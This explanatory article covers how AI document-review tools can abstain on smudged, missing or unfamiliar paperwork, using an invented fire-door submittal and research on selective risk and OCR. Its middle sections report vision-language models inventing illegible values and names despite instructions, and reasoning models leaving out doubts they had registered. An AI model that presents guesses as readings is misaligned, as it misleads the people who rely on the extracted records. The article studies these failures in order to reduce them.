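# How AI document-review tools can abstain on poor or incomplete documents and pass them to people

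## What a review tool can do with a document it cannot read properly

AI document-review tools read paperwork that people submit for a decision, such as benefit applications, insurance claims, invoices, medical records, or product data for a building. The tool has to extract certain values, called fields, such as a date or an amount, and check them against a list of requirements. The result is called a finding, for example that an invoice matches its purchase order.

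Much of the paperwork arrives in poor condition because fax machines drop strokes, phone cameras blur small print, and senders forget attachments. A clerk who cannot make out a number usually asks someone, but many tools return a number anyway, and it looks like every other number in the output. A tool can instead abstain, which means it declines to give a value or finding and says so, and the item goes elsewhere. Abstention is a large part of what engineers call graceful degradation, where a tool visibly does less on a bad input but keeps what it could do reliably. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice-processing tool that works this way. When a document fails at one of the early steps, the tool sends it to manual inspection instead of producing an unreliable extraction.

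### An invented fire-door submittal

In construction, a submittal is a package of documents that a contractor sends to the architect for review, usually before ordering the product. In this invented example, a contractor proposes a steel fire door for an exit stairway that connects six stories. The cover sheet lists four attachments: a data sheet, a hardware list, a fire-test certificate and an air-leakage report. The data sheet and hardware list are easy to read. The certificate came by fax, and the testing laboratory's name is legible on the letterhead, but the rating is smudged and could be 45 or 90 minutes. The air-leakage report is missing.

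The review needs ten values. Five are on the data sheet (manufacturer, model, width, height and core material), two are on the hardware list (closer and latch), and two are on the certificate (laboratory and rating). The last, the leakage rate, is in the report that nobody sent.

A fire door's rating is how long the door withstood a fire test. The Steel Door Institute's *Basic Fire Door, Fire Door Frame, Transom/Sidelight Frame, and Window Frame Requirements* lists ratings of 20, 45, 60 and 90 minutes. It adds that many fire doors must also hold back smoke, which is why the leakage rate matters. The rating a door needs depends on the wall around it. Under the International Building Code, a model code widely used in the United States, an exit stairway that connects four or more stories needs a two-hour wall. Glass Magazine explains that such a wall requires a 90-minute door, so the door fails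 there if the smudge is a 45. The table in the ICC's *Errata 2018 IBC* (2021), a correction sheet from the body that publishes the code, allows a 45-minute door in certain one-hour walls, where the door would pass on either reading of the smudge.

Mix-ups between these two ratings seem to happen. InspectMind, which sells submittal-review software, claims that its tool caught 45-minute door hardware on a live project where the specification required 90-minute hardware.

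### How a smudge becomes a finding

A review tool works in stages, each passing its output to the next. When files arrive, the tool sorts them by type and splits combined files into separate documents. The tool that Gosmar and Zenezini describe identifies an invoice's supplier from the top 40% of the page, where the letterhead sits, and a second component separates invoices that came in one batch. A mistake at this stage affects the later ones. If the tool files a certificate as a data sheet, for example, it will look for the wrong fields.

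Next the tool straightens and resizes the page image. The fax machine has already destroyed part of the rating, and shrinking the image can destroy more of it.

The tool then has to read the document. Some tools use optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of text into characters, usually with a confidence score for each word. Others use a vision-language model, which generates text from images and text, so it can read a page without separate OCR. Such a model may not supply a confidence score, and because it generates text that fits the context, it can replace a smudged rating with a plausible one. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical framework without experiments, Lonkar (2026) says tools should record a missing confidence score as unavailable. Recording it as zero, or filling in another number, would hide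 the fact that nobody measured it.

Extraction takes the characters and assigns them to fields. Lonkar distinguishes the characters as printed, the standardized value, and what that value means, which tools can easily conflate. On the certificate these might be "9O min" with a letter O, the number 90, and the rating of one particular door model. Changing the O to a zero is harmless on a sharp page, but on a smudged one it repairs uncertain text without leaving a trace, which Lonkar's rules forbid. A tool can also read a number correctly and put it in the wrong field. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, a paper on databases that software compiles from scientific papers, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate kind of error from a misread digit.

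The tool then checks the value against the requirement. The specification requires 90 minutes and the field contains 90, so the check passes without going back to the page. Nothing else on the certificate constrains the rating, and a range check would pass either 45 or 90 because both are real ratings. Misreadings are easier to catch on an invoice, because its numbers constrain each other. Gosmar and Zenezini's tool verifies that subtotal plus tax equals the total and that the invoice date comes before the due date, so a misread digit often breaks a sum. But Lonkar warns that sums can match by coincidence, and wants the tool to report the arithmetic separately from the reading.

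The finding then reads "Fire rating 90 minutes, complies". The architect approves the door, someone copies the rating into the door schedule, and it later goes into the building's maintenance records. No one reading the schedule or the records can tell the 90 from a value the tool read off a clean page. Manoj and colleagues describe how errors spread the same way in science, where later papers copy them from earlier ones.

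The remedy is to record any doubt about a value alongside the value itself. Manoj and colleagues' pipeline gives every value a status (accepted, review or rejected) and records a reason for each one it holds for review or rejects. Lonkar also wants a pointer to the value's place on the page, and separate labels for values that are missing, illegible, ambiguous or not applicable, because an empty cell could mean any of the four.

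### Degraded, unfamiliar and incomplete documents

The faxed certificate is a degraded input, a document whose image is hard to read. The submittal is an incomplete input, one that lacks a page, attachment or answer the review needs, because its leakage report is missing. The remaining defect is an unfamiliar input, a document unlike those the developers built or tested the tool on. The fire-door package has no example of this, but a foreign laboratory's certificate that gives the rating as a class code would be one, even if it were perfectly legible.

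It helps to keep these problems apart because their remedies differ. A person may be able to read a degraded page, and the sender may have a better copy. Another copy of an unfamiliar page, such as a foreign certificate, will not help, but a reviewer who knows such certificates can read it easily. A report the contractor has not sent has to be obtained before any reviewer can read it.

Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can abstain, whereas an ordinary model always returns an answer, even when it is likely to be wrong. The survey separates ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the input and more training data may not help, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training examples. The smudged rating fits ambiguity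 and the foreign certificate fits novelty, but only loosely, since a bad enough scan is also unlike anything in the training data. Incomplete submissions fit neither category well, because the model may have correctly read every page that arrived.

The distinction affects where in the tool a test can go. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a filter in front of the model can catch novelty, because it only has to compare the new document with earlier ones. Catching ambiguity generally takes information from the model itself, such as its confidence in the answer. To notice the missing leakage report, the tool needs only the cover sheet or some other list of what should have come.

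### Four responses, and why one answer per document is wasteful

The simplest response to a flawed document is to accept it, which is right when the flaw, such as a stain in the margin, affects nothing the review needs. The tool can also accept part of the document and flag the rest. It can send the whole document to a person, which makes sense when it may have misidentified the document's type, because every field is then in doubt. Or it can return the document to the sender.

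Architects were returning incomplete submittals long before software did. *Submittal Triage* (Schmalz, 2025), a practice note from the American Institute of Architects, recommends a quick check within a day of receipt, because the time allowed for review is probably running while the architect holds the package. It recommends returning incomplete submittals marked "not reviewed", unless the architect and contractor have agreed on partial ones. EKU's *Submittal Review* (2023), a university's rule for its building projects, lets the architect hold an incomplete package briefly, for example while waiting for a faxed clarification, and then requires rejection. Colorado Springs Utilities' *Submittal Procedures* are stricter and call for returning packages without a full index and page numbers.

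Under rules like these, the missing leakage report alone could be enough to return the fire door documents. Reading the rest is still useful because the return note can then ask for the report and a legible certificate together, which saves the contractor a second round of corrections.

Many workflows nevertheless give each document a single yes or no. For the fire door, "no" means that a person retypes eight values the tool had read correctly, and "yes" means that the smudged value is accepted with them. The wasted work grows with the number of fields. Suppose a tool can accept any given field 80% of the time, and each document has ten fields. If the fields failed independently, all ten would be acceptable in 0.8^10 of the documents, or about 11%, and people would redo the other 89%. Real defects cluster, since one bad fax spoils several fields at once, so the true waste is smaller, but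 it is still large when the defect affects only one line on one page.

*Reliable Multilabel Classification* (Nguyen and Hüllermeier, 2019) gives a formal basis for abstaining on only part of an item. A model that assigns several labels to one item answers for the labels it is certain of and abstains on the others. The paper ranks a correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention above a wrong answer. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) applies this idea to documents. Four combinations of reading and extraction software process the same image. The system accepts a field when all four agree, settles some disagreements by majority or by a fixed rule, and leaves the remaining conflicts to a person.

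A tool can split up a document only so finely. Lonkar points out that confidence in individual characters does not carry over to the relation between them. A tool might read "90" and the model number correctly but still assign the rating to the wrong door if the certificate covers several. Accepting eight values is also not the same as approving the door. *The Submittals Agent* (Seelam, Ganupa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that pulls submittal requirements out of construction specifications. Its language model is restricted to extracting defined items, and people interpret the contract.

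Here is what a guessing tool and an abstaining tool might each report on the fire door.

| Item | Guessing tool | Abstaining tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data sheet and hardware list | Seven values | The same seven values |
| Testing laboratory | Name | Name |
| Fire rating | 90 minutes, complies | Ambiguous, 45 or 90 minutes; no finding; image of the line attached |
| Air-leakage rate | No entry, because no check failed | Absent; the cover sheet lists the report but no file arrived |
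| Whole submittal | Complies | Eight values accepted, two open, no overall finding |

The abstaining tool gives both candidates for the rating, following Lonkar's advice to label an unresolvable field with a set of values or an explicit state. This is more useful than reporting "illegible". If the wall needs only a 45-minute door, the tool could even report that the rating complies without identifying the exact rating, provided the strokes rule out 20 minutes.

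### Counting what the tool accepts

Most tools give each value they extract a confidence score, which is meant to show how likely the value is to be correct, and abstain when the score falls below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong value would do compared with how much work a human check takes.

Suppose a tool reads 100 fields and accepts 80 of them, and 4 of those 80 are wrong. Coverage is the share of items the tool accepts without review:

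coverage = 80 / 100 = 80%

The accepted error rate is the share of accepted items that are wrong:

accepted error rate = 4 / 80 = 5%

The abstention rate is one minus coverage, here 20%. Research papers call the error rate among accepted items selective risk and define both coverage and selective risk in terms of probability, as Lonkar and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) do. If c(X) is the score for an item X and t is the threshold, coverage is P(c(X) ≥ t), and selective risk is E[ℓ | c(X) ≥ t], the average loss ℓ over the accepted items. When ℓ is 1 for a wrong value and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the share of accepted items that are wrong.

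The base error rate is the share of items that would be wrong if the tool accepted everything. To find it, someone has to check the values that the tool withheld. If 11 of the 20 were wrong, the base error rate is (4 + 11) / 100, or 15%, and abstention has cut the error rate among accepted values to a third of that. The other 9 withheld values were right, so checking them corrected no errors. If only 1 of the 20 had been wrong, the base error rate would have been 5%, the same as the accepted error rate, and withholding 20 fields at random would have worked as well on average.

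Coverage and accepted error rate can each mislead when reported alone. A tool that accepts only one easy field out of 100 has an accepted error rate of zero but is useless, so Lonkar requires authors to report coverage alongside accuracy. Raising the threshold never increases coverage. It usually lowers the accepted error rate, but not always. If a higher threshold removes 10 correct values from the 80 accepted and keeps all 4 wrong ones, the rate rises from 5% (4 in 80) to 5.7% (4 in 70). This happens when wrong values have high scores, as a guess at a smudged rating might.

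For the fire door, the abstaining tool accepts eight values out of ten, a coverage of 80%. An office that excludes fields whose pages are missing would count eight out of nine, or 89%, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which fields were counted. The guessing tool returns nine values. If the true rating is 45 minutes, one of the nine is wrong, an error rate of 11%. The rate would be the same if the latch name were wrong instead. For this reason, Lonkar sets separate error limits for critical fields and does not let good results elsewhere make up for a failure there.

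## Testing whether a reading model guesses at text it cannot see

A tool's output for the smudged fire rating depends on how it reads text. Conventional OCR matches shapes to characters and has little information about which words usually follow which. On a bad fax it tends to return a broken string, such as "9O rnin" for "90 min", often with a low confidence score, and anyone who sees the string will check the original page.

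A vision-language model can transcribe the same smudge as "90 minutes" because it generates each piece of text from both the image and the text so far. When the image is unclear, the output depends mostly on the preceding words, and the most likely continuation after "fire rating" is a common rating.

The same thing happens with legible text. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give the example of the typo "prbolem", which a vision-language model often transcribes as "problem". To measure this, they took 1,455 single-page texts in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and turned the results into sharp page images. Some alterations scrambled the inner letters of words, and others replaced letters with random ones or lookalikes. The correct transcription is the altered text, so a model that returns the original word has rewritten the page.

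Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems. When the conventional OCR programs Tesseract and docTR misread a scrambled English word, they never replaced it with the original word. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 24% of its misreadings, and olmOCR-2, a model built for documents, did so in 59%. Gemini 3 Flash never did, so this behavior is not inevitable in vision-language models.

Accuracy on clean pages does not reveal which models guess at text they cannot see. Gemini 3 Flash and a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, both misread 0.35% of words on unaltered pages. On pages with scrambled words, the error rate on nearby unaltered words rose about 1.2-fold for Gemini and 6.3-fold for Qwen.

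The researchers also examined the inside of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, while it read a single highlighted word. At some stages of processing, the model gave a scrambled word more attention (a measure of how much each part of the image influences the output) than the intact one. It had evidently registered the damage, yet it still rewrote 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, and none with eight or more. Form fields may therefore be vulnerable because they are often short, although the experiment used ordinary running text. In other cases the model returned a different, prominent word from the same page. On a certificate that covers several doors, such an error could assign one door's rating to another.

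### Why training favors a guess

A language model first learns from a large body of text and is then trained further to make its answers useful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both stages encourage guessing. The first stage teaches patterns, but some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A certificate number is probably such a fact, since it is hard to predict from other text.

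The second stage could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think it mostly fails to do so because of how developers score their models. The usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model thinks the smudged rating has a 60% chance of being 90 minutes and a 40% chance of being 45. Answering 90 earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better, as it would even with a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

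They propose that a test should state a confidence level t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the guess at the fire rating scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, and abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues base their case on proofs and the survey of benchmarks; they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less.

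*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It compared two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing facts, and their working sometimes included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models carry internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to state it.

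Kirichenko and colleagues tested a family of models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The models abstained less after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped but did not solve the problem.

These results come from typed questions put to models from early 2025 or earlier. Many of the questions also lack information altogether, so they are more like the missing leakage report than the smudged rating.

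### Rewarding a model for leaving a blank

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model to leave out characters that nobody could read. They also built KIE-HVQA, a benchmark for this problem with 400 test items. Each item pairs a damaged image of a document, such as an identity card, an invoice or a prescription, with a question about a value on it. Some of the images come from existing collections, including one of photographed receipts. The researchers generated templates for the identity documents and filled them with fictional people's details.

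To make an item, they located each character of the answer on the image and applied random damage, such as blur or occlusion. They then sorted the characters into three classes, each with its own correct response:

- Legible characters, which the model should copy.
- Characters that are partly obscured but still readable to a person, which the model should mark as damaged and also copy.
- Unrecognizable characters, which the model should replace with a space.

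In one example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a completely covered "ti". The correct transcription is "Beau  ful", with two spaces in the gap. A person could easily complete the word, but filling in a dosage or an identity number the same way would produce a made-up value.

The reward compares the model's output with the correct one in three places: the unclear characters, the clear characters and the final text. Each comparison gives a similarity

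s = 1 − d/L

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other, and L is the length of the longer string. The core of the reward is a weighted sum, c₁ × s(unclear) + c₂ × s(clear) + c₃ × s(final). He and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on worked examples. They then had it generate several answers to each question and adjusted it toward the answers that scored above the group's average.

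| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained model, worked examples only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
| Trained model, with the reward stage | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The fully trained model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o by about 28 points on average. It scored 180, 179 and 183 on three ordinary reading tests, compared with the original model's 181, 181 and 182, so learning to leave blanks did not noticeably harm its other reading. When the researchers rewarded the model only for clear characters, its score on unclear ones fell from 61.34 to 44.15.

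The 28-point gap is harder to interpret than it looks. The scores measure average similarity, so 58 does not mean that the model got 58% of the fields right. A model that writes out "Beautiful" in full adds two letters it cannot see, yet still scores 1 − 2/9, or 0.78, for the final text. GPT-4o also scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, which is strange. Part of its deficit probably comes from the answer format, which the trained model had been trained to use. That model had also been trained on receipts from one of the collections used to build the test.

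The benchmark has other limits. The damage is simulated, and a fax or a creased photocopy may degrade text in ways that the software does not imitate. Language models, including a GPT model, also helped judge which damaged characters were still visible, so the labels depend partly on the kind of system being tested. The comparison covers only models available by mid-2025.

Tests of later models do not suggest that general progress has removed the problem. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 models on 812 items under visual damage and found that models that were more accurate on clean images were not necessarily more robust. Performance fell much more on charts and tables than on ordinary documents, which matters for submittals because hardware lists and door schedules are usually tables.

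### Invented names in a Uruguayan archive

The best recent evidence on real damage comes from historical documents. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open systems on 175 pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship. The pages are mostly typewritten reports that survive as noisy black-and-white microfilm scans. Researchers use the archive to investigate human rights abuses, so a wrong name in a transcription can do harm.

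The CER in the title is the character error rate, the standard measure of transcription quality:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and N is the number of characters in the correct transcription. By this measure, the best vision-language models were by far the most accurate on a typical page. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.72%, against 5.74% for docTR and 11.86% for Tesseract. Its mean CER was 11.17% because a few pages had very high error rates. Models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating text. Those failures are at least easy to detect, because they raise the error rate.

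Invented text barely raises the character error rate (CER). On a page of 2,000 characters, a CER of 1.72% means about 34 wrong characters, which could be 34 missing accents that a historian would hardly notice or three false surnames of about 11 letters each. On a 1,000-character fire-door certificate, transcribing "45" as "90" adds 0.2 percentage points.

Gardella and colleagues found invented text when they read the models' transcriptions. For a patch of page with no recoverable text, most of the models they show produced plausible words, but the words differed from model to model. Since every model had the same image, this suggests the models supplied the words themselves. The researchers had instructed every model that accepted free-form prompts not to invent missing text and to use a special marker for anything unreadable. Some models also added people to lists of names who were not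 on the page, even where the print was clear. Elsewhere, they replaced one person or country with another, mostly in passages that a person could easily read.

The study gives examples of these errors but does not count them. It shows that a model with a low error rate can still invent text despite an explicit instruction, but not how often this happens.

### Greek and Arabic editions

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) does give counts. The researchers compared five open vision-language models with two conventional programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on 90 pages of Ancient Greek editions and 140 pages of Arabic books. They also rendered clean pages with heavily scrambled letters, much as Lee and colleagues did, and measured how much each system's error rate rose.

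| Measure | Five vision-language models | Kraken | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median CER, Greek | 4.1% to 8.0% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| Median CER, Arabic | 10.5% to 20.8% | 3.1% | 24.6% |
| Rise in CER with scrambled letters, Greek | 12.6 to 42.5 points | 2.8 points | 6.1 points |
| Rise in CER with scrambled letters, Arabic | 10.6 to 26.2 points | 2.5 points | 5.7 points |
| Misread words that came out as real words, Greek | 27.2% (pooled) | 17.1% | 21.2% |
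| Misread words that came out as real words, Arabic | 44.5% (pooled) | 21.9% | 34.3% |

In both languages, every vision-language model lost more accuracy on the scrambled pages than either conventional program, Kraken or Tesseract. Accuracy on real scans does not separate the two types of software this way. Kraken did well because its developers had trained it on similar books, while Tesseract, which had no such training, was less accurate than most of the vision-language models.

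Conventional OCR errors can also look like good text, though less often than those of vision-language models. About a third of Tesseract's Arabic misreadings were real words. Vision-language models also made some conspicuous errors. A few of their outputs repeated one word over and over, contained stray formatting code, or switched to Latin letters in the middle of an Arabic line, which neither conventional program did.

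Karamolegkou and colleagues are careful about the cause. The models may have been repairing the scrambled words, or they may simply read unfamiliar letter sequences badly. To investigate, the researchers calculated how much the image contributed to each piece of output t in three of the models:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt)

Here p is the probability the model gives to t, computed with and without the page image. A gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write t without seeing the page. In Greek, the gain was lower for olmOCR-2's whole-word substitutions than for its small slips, which fits guessing. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the gain was higher for whole-word substitutions. Those errors depended on the image, so a fluent wrong word does not prove that the model ignored the page.

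Correcting the transcriptions afterwards was also unreliable. When the researchers had a language model do this without seeing the images, it significantly improved the transcriptions from four of seven systems in Greek but worsened those from six of seven in Arabic.

### A masking test on real documents

An office can test whether a particular tool guesses on its paperwork by using documents whose values it already knows. None of these studies can show this for a particular tool and office.

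Testers can start with documents that people have reviewed and choose fields that matter, such as ratings, dates and amounts. They can then make copies with some of those fields damaged, covering some with a patch of the page's background color so that nothing remains and blurring others to different degrees. Black boxes alone are a poor choice because they look like deliberate redactions, which a tool may treat differently from a smudge.

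The copies need to be flat images, because a PDF can contain a hidden text layer that still holds the value. The rest of the package also needs checking. If the data sheet gives the fire rating too, a tool can report the rating without guessing.

Next, two people who have not seen the originals read the blurred fields. A field counts as readable if both get it right and as unreadable if neither can make it out, and the rest are dropped. The test also needs plenty of undamaged fields, since otherwise a tool that always abstains would get a perfect score.

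The tester then runs the tool with its normal settings and sorts the results into correct readings, misreadings and needless refusals for readable fields, and correct refusals and inventions for unreadable ones. If the tool fills in an unreadable field with the true value, that still counts as an invention, because nothing on the page supported it.

These are invented counts for two tools on 300 fields:

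| Result | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| **200 readable fields** | | |
| Correct readings | 190 | 170 |
| Misreadings | 6 | 4 |
| Needless refusals | 4 | 26 |
| **100 unreadable fields** | | |
| Correct refusals | 30 | 92 |
| Inventions | 70 | 8 |

Tool A invents a value for 70% of the unreadable fields and Tool B for 8%, but Tool B also refuses 13% of the readable fields, compared with 2% for Tool A. If the office counted only correct readings, as most benchmarks would, Tool A would score 190 and Tool B 170.

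The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose reverses the result. At t = 0.5 each wrong value loses one point, so Tool A scores 190 − 76 = 114 and Tool B scores 170 − 12 = 158. At t = 0.9 each wrong value loses nine points, so Tool A scores −494 and Tool B scores 62. The tools tie when the penalty is about 0.3 points, so Tool A is better only for an office that considers a wrong value much less important than a right one.

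The raw totals exaggerate how much the tools would differ in daily use, because a third of the test fields are unreadable and real paperwork usually has a smaller share. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 incoming fields are unreadable. At the rates in the table, Tool A would return 434 wrong values (294 misreadings and 140 inventions) and Tool B would return 212. Tool B would also refuse 1,274 readable fields, against 196 for Tool A. Choosing Tool B would therefore mean roughly five extra checks for each error avoided.

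Small tests can also make a tool look more reliable than it is. If it invents nothing in 100 unreadable fields, its true invention rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Comparing the undamaged fields on damaged pages with the same fields on clean copies is also useful, because Lee and colleagues found that altered words can cause errors in the text around them.

The same documents can show whether the tool rewrites text it can read. A tester changes a sharp "90 minutes" to an equally sharp "95 minutes", which is not a usual fire rating. An accurate tool returns 95, which the later check against the specification can flag as odd. If the tool returns 90, it has replaced legible text with a more likely value, and a clearer scan would not have helped.

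## Catching unreadable scans and unfamiliar document types on arrival

A masking test measures how often a tool guesses but doesn't prevent the guessing. A tool can avoid some guesses by checking on arrival, before it extracts any values, whether each document's image is readable and whether the document is a type it can handle. Both checks are quick, so the sender may still be at the counter or on the upload page when the result comes back.

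### Measuring the image

Resolution is the number of dots, or pixels, per inch of paper. The resolution recorded in the file can be misleading, because software can enlarge a coarse image to 300 dots per inch without adding detail.

A skew, or tilt, of 2 degrees moves the end of an 8-inch line by 8 × tan 2°, or 0.28 inches. Lines of 12-point text are about 0.17 inches apart, so a program that cuts the page into horizontal strips would mix words from neighboring lines. Skew is easy to fix. The software tries small rotations and keeps the one that lines up the dark pixels in the clearest rows.

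Contrast is the difference in brightness between ink and paper. Pencil and old thermal receipts have little of it.

A common measure of sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian. The Laplacian compares the brightness I of each pixel with that of its four neighbors:

L(x, y) = I(x−1, y) + I(x+1, y) + I(x, y−1) + I(x, y+1) − 4 × I(x, y)

The Laplacian is zero on blank paper and far from zero at an abrupt edge. The variance measures how widely its values differ across the page, so a page with many abrupt edges gets a high score. Suppose four pixels across the edge of a vertical stroke have the values 255, 255, 0 and 0, from white to black. The Laplacian is −255 on one side of the edge and +255 on the other. Blur might change the pixels to 255, 170, 85 and 0, which shrinks those results to −85 and +85. Variance depends on the squares of these numbers, so it falls to a ninth of its earlier value.

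A single cutoff will not suit every document. A sharp page with three lines of text has few edges and can score lower than a blurred page full of text. Specks of dirt also raise the score. An office would do better with a separate cutoff for each document type.

Contrast and sharpness are almost useless for judging whether a traditional fax is readable. The machine turns every dot pure black or pure white, so the contrast is perfect, every edge is abrupt, and the smudged fire rating could score as well as a clean one.

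A quick pass with conventional OCR gives another measure, its confidence in each word, which should fall when a fax has broken strokes. But OCR scores only the words it finds. If it misses a faint line, the words on that line get no score, and the page average may even rise.

Omissions of this kind seem to be common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compared the output of two OCR programs, Amazon Textract and Tesseract, on 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco companies' files. Tesseract returned 18% fewer words. Textract found no text on 15,979 pages and Tesseract found none on 13,833, but only 4,253 pages came back empty from both. There is no correct transcription to check against, so some of the extra words may be stray marks that one program read as text. Either way, a tool should treat an empty or nearly empty result as a warning.

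### How many rows of dots a fax gives a letter

Ordinary fax machines follow ITU's T.4 standard, *Standardization of Group 3 facsimile terminals for document transmission*. A draft reproduced in *Rfc 0804* gives a normal vertical resolution of 3.85 lines per millimeter (about 98 per inch) and an optional finer one of 7.7 (about 196 per inch). Office scanners commonly use 300 lines per inch.

Small print on a certificate might be 8-point type. A point is 1/72 of an inch. In a typical typeface, a lowercase "e" is about half the type size, or 4 points high, and a digit is about 5.6 points high. The number of rows a character spans in a scan is its height in points, divided by 72, times the scan's lines per inch.

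| Setting | Lines an inch | Rows for a lowercase "e" | Rows for a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fax | 98 | 5 | 8 |
| Fine fax | 196 | 11 | 15 |
| Office scan | 300 | 17 | 23 |

An "e" has three horizontal strokes and two gaps, so it needs at least five rows even when they line up exactly with the rows. Normal fax gives it about five. If the alignment is slightly off, a gap fills in and the letter may look like an "o" or a "c". Digits do somewhat better with eight rows, but a 6 and an 8 differ only by a short piece of stroke that may be a row or two high.

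The draft specifies a higher horizontal resolution, with 1,728 dots along a 215-millimeter line, or about 204 per inch, so a fax sent on the normal setting loses mostly vertical detail. The sender can double the number of rows by pressing a button to switch to the fine setting.

### Why a page average misses one bad field

A page can pass every check and still have an unreadable field. Suppose the smudged rating covers a patch 1 inch wide and 1/8 inch high on a letter-size page. The patch is 0.13% of the page's area, so losing all detail there hardly changes a whole-page average. Averaging word confidence has the same weakness. If the certificate has 300 words, and the OCR software gives the rating a confidence of 0.40 and every other word 0.98, the average is 0.978.

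The tool can avoid this by dividing the page into small tiles and recording measurements for each one on arrival. Once extraction has located the rating, the tool can use the measurements from that tile in the confidence score for the value. The page average is still useful for catching pages that are bad all over, such as a photograph of a form taken in a dark room.

### Whether quality ratings predict reading errors

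In *DocIQ*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) also trained a model to match people's ratings of document images. They printed a range of documents and took 500 phone photographs with five kinds of defect: shadows, objects covering part of the page, blur, creases, and the wavy patterns that appear in photographs of screens. They then ran each photograph through ten random combinations of image-cleaning software, which gave 5,000 images. Fifteen people rated each image for overall quality, sharpness and color.

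The model receives the image and a map of its text, tables and figures. On images held back for testing, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings of overall quality (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship). The best of six general-purpose image raters reached 0.86.

Ma and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.91 with OCR accuracy on 2,130 phone photographs from the SmartDoc-QA collection. For this test, the model learned from the OCR accuracy of other photographs in the collection. The result shows that software can learn to predict reading errors from an image. It isn't evidence that pages people find clear are also easy for software to read, because the test didn't use people's ratings.

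Even that result may not hold for new documents. *Q-Doc* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SmartDoc-QA contains photographs of only 30 different documents. The *DocIQ* paper does not mention keeping photographs of the same document together when splitting the collection into training and test sets, so the model may have trained on other photographs of the documents it was tested on.

Huang and colleagues used 4,260 photographs from the same collection to test whether general vision-language models can judge image quality. They asked six models to rate each photograph with one of five words, from "excellent" to "bad", and compared the ratings with the collection's quality scores, which come from OCR accuracy. The best model, DeepSeek-VL2, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with those scores. Telling it to consider the edges of the text, the lighting and any shadows raised this to 0.46.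 GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.13. When asked to choose between poor lighting, motion blur, poor focus and no defect, GPT-4o was right on 38% of the photographs with at most one defect, compared with 25% for random guessing.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, an office should not assume that a model able to read documents can also tell when one is too poor to read.

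High resolution does not guarantee a good reading either. Zhang (2025), in *OCR-Quality*, converted 1,000 PDF pages from textbooks, papers and e-books to images at 300 dots per inch and had a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, transcribe them. One person compared each transcription with its page and rated 507 excellent, 305 good, 84 fair and 104 poor. The fair and poor transcriptions, almost a fifth of the total, had noticeable errors or worse. Many of these failures probably came from difficult layouts and formulas, which no measure of blur or contrast would detect.

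None of these studies directly tests whether people's ratings of an image predict reading errors. An office can test any quality score on known documents like those in the masking test. Suppose the tool misreads something on 60 of 1,000 such pages. If 30 of those 60 are among the 100 pages with the lowest quality scores, rejecting the 100 would catch half of the misread pages but also turn away 70 that the tool read correctly. If only 6 are among the 100, the score works no better than picking pages at random.

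### What to do with a bad page

If the sender is still present and has the paper in hand, the tool should ask for another scan. The request should name a specific fault, such as "too dark" rather than "poor quality", so that the sender knows what to change. Simple measurements work well for this because each one corresponds to a particular fault. The cutoff can be strict, since a false alarm takes the sender perhaps half a minute to deal with. It should be looser once the sender has left, because a new copy may then take days to arrive.

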